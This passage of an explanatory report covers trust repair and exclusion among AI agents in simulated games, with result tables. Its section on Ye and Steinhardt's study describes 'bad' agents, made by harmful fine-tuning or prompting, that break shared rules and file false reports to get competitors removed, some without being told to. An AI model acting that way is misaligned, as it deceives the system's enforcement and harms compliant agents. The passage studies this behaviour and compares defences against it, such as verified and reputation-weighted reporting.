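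Shah and Pashea studied repair by making one partner a trusting cooperator for 80 rounds, a hostile exploiter for the next 40, and a trusting cooperator again for the last 80. They ran each version of the agent 20 times.

| Initial confidence | Reaction to evidence | Share of repair rounds spent with the former betrayer | Later payoff relative to before the betrayal | Rounds before returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
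| Low | Strong | 52.9% | 1.043 | 14.5 |
| Low | Weak | 68.4% | 1.063 | 6.7 |
| Medium | Strong | 58.4% | 1.021 | 10.3 |
| High | Strong | 57.7% | 0.989 | 3.5 |
| High | Weak | 61.3% | 1.010 | 7.9 |
| No affect | – | 58.6% | 1.042 | 12.4 |

Every version chose the former betrayer in more than half of the repair rounds, although there were three other partners. The version without affect did about as well as the standard version with medium initial confidence. An agent therefore doesn't need this kind of affect to resume dealings with a partner that has changed, but its settings may influence how it does so. With 20 runs per version, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

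The measures also rank the agents differently. The agent with high initial confidence and strong reactions came back soonest, after 3.5 rounds, but its payoff recovered least. The times exclude runs in which the agent never came back, up to four of the 20 runs for some versions.

Payoff recovery is an especially weak measure in this game. An agent that never invested again would still get 10 points per round. Full investment with a trusting cooperator, which cooperates 95 per cent of the time, yields about 12.1 on average. Such an agent could therefore expect at least 82 per cent of its earlier payoff without trusting anyone again.

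The simulation does capture one way a victim can prevent reconciliation, since partners become more hostile when the agent invests little. If the agent invests nothing with a trusting partner, that partner has a 10 per cent chance of remaining trusting in the next round and a 40 per cent chance of becoming hostile. A hostile cooperator cooperates 55 per cent of the time, too rarely for investing to bring an immediate gain, so a suspicious agent can turn a reformed partner into one worth avoiding.

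### What these results suggest about ignorance

None of the 2026 results come from an offender that misunderstood what its victim wanted. Chen's scripted partner gives wrong answers, and Shah and Pashea's partner changes its behaviour on a schedule. The victims can't correct either partner. When an offender acts out of ignorance, the victim can often end the offence by sending a message, so trust could recover much faster. People also punish intentional offences more than accidental harm, as Fischbacher and Utikal (2010) note, so findings about betrayal may overstate how much trust an ignorant offender loses once the victim knows the reason.

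They could also understate the loss if the victim doesn't know the reason for the offences. If A doesn't know B's type, it offends every time until somebody tells it. In Chen's game, consecutive failures caused the most lasting suspicion. If B behaved like Opus or Sonnet, it would judge an honest mistake more harshly than occasional carelessness, and each delivery it accepted without sending a message would make A's reputation harder to repair.

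After many morning deliveries, Shah and Pashea's agent would be confident that A comes in the morning. If a neighbour then told A the right hour, the first evening delivery would surprise the agent and lower its confidence in its model of A, although the relationship had just improved. An agent that knew about the message could predict the change. An experiment on ignorance would therefore need to vary whether the offender knew what the victim wanted, whether anybody told it, and whether the victim knew about the message.

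### When to exclude the offender instead

The alternative to reconciliation is to stop dealing with the offender or remove it from the system. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested removal in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbot services, and fishing from a shared lake. The agents received the rules in their prompts and could report each other for breaking them. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

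Half of the agents were "good" agents, meant to follow the rules. The researchers created the other half, the "bad" agents, either by training a model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or by prompting it to win at all costs. Some prompts also told these agents to misuse the reports. In the simplest system, one report was enough to remove an agent. Bad agents filed false reports against their competitors, even when nobody had trained or told them to. When the bad agents came from harmful training, the marketing and chatbot systems removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

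Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other systems. "Checked" has a small language model verify each report before removing anyone. "Backfire" does the same, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. The other two systems give each reporter a reputation and verify a claim only when the combined reputation of the agents making it is high enough. One of these, EscRepVote, makes each false report more damaging than the last.

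The scores below compare how many rule-breakers each system removed in the chatbot setting with how many compliant agents it removed. Random removal would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| | Bad agents trained on harmful material | Bad agents told explicitly to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| One report removes | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reputation | 1.41 | 1.62 |
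| Reputation with growing penalties (EscRepVote) | 2.39 | 1.83 |

Backfire works very well against blatant abuse but does worse than chance against subtler abuse, because it treats a good agent's honest error the same as a malicious report. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

It also leaves reporters a way back. In the version where the first false report counts three times as much as an accurate one, a reporter with $v$ accurate reports and $f$ false ones has a reputation of

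$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+3(1+2+\dots+f)}.$$

A new agent starts at 2/3. One false report halves its score to 1/3, and it then needs six accurate reports to return to 2/3. After two false reports, it needs 18. An agent can therefore recover from an occasional mistake, but repeated mistakes soon become too many to make up for. Agents that the system has removed for breaking rules cannot recover this way.

An agent also counts as a rule-breaker in the scores if it broke a rule even once, so removing an agent after a single honest mistake counts as a success. Every agent here had the rules in its prompt, but the same standard would be too harsh for violations of private preferences.

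#### The choice in the delivery example

Suppose B can replace A with a new courier that it trusts equally, at 0.70. B would have to tell the new courier its preferred hour as well. With the earlier figures, B expects 0.35 from the next delivery by either courier, so it gains nothing by replacing an offender that acted out of ignorance and can be informed. If B keeps A and A comes in the evening, B expects about 1.3 from the delivery after that, and A is clearly better than a new courier. If A comes in the morning again, B expects about −2.2 from A's following delivery and should switch.

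Even after the message, the chance of another morning delivery is 0.275. If a morning delivery gave B less than about −5.3, instead of −4, B would do better to refuse the parcel than to test A. A stranger B trusted equally would be no better, so B would need a courier with a proven record or a way to inspect A's plan in advance.

B can stop using A without asking for its removal from the whole system. If A were removed, morning types, who get 2 from its morning deliveries, would lose a useful courier because of an offence that doesn't affect them. Removal is justified when the offence shows that A is dangerous to others too, as deliberate false reports do, or when A causes serious harm and nobody can correct it. Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents are good candidates for removal because many of them already know the rule and break it anyway.

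Before removing an agent for violating a private preference, a system could check whether anyone had told the agent about it. If nobody had, the system could tell the agent and wait for its next delivery, unless another offence would do too much damage. Ye and Steinhardt tested only removal as a penalty and leave richer penalties to future work.
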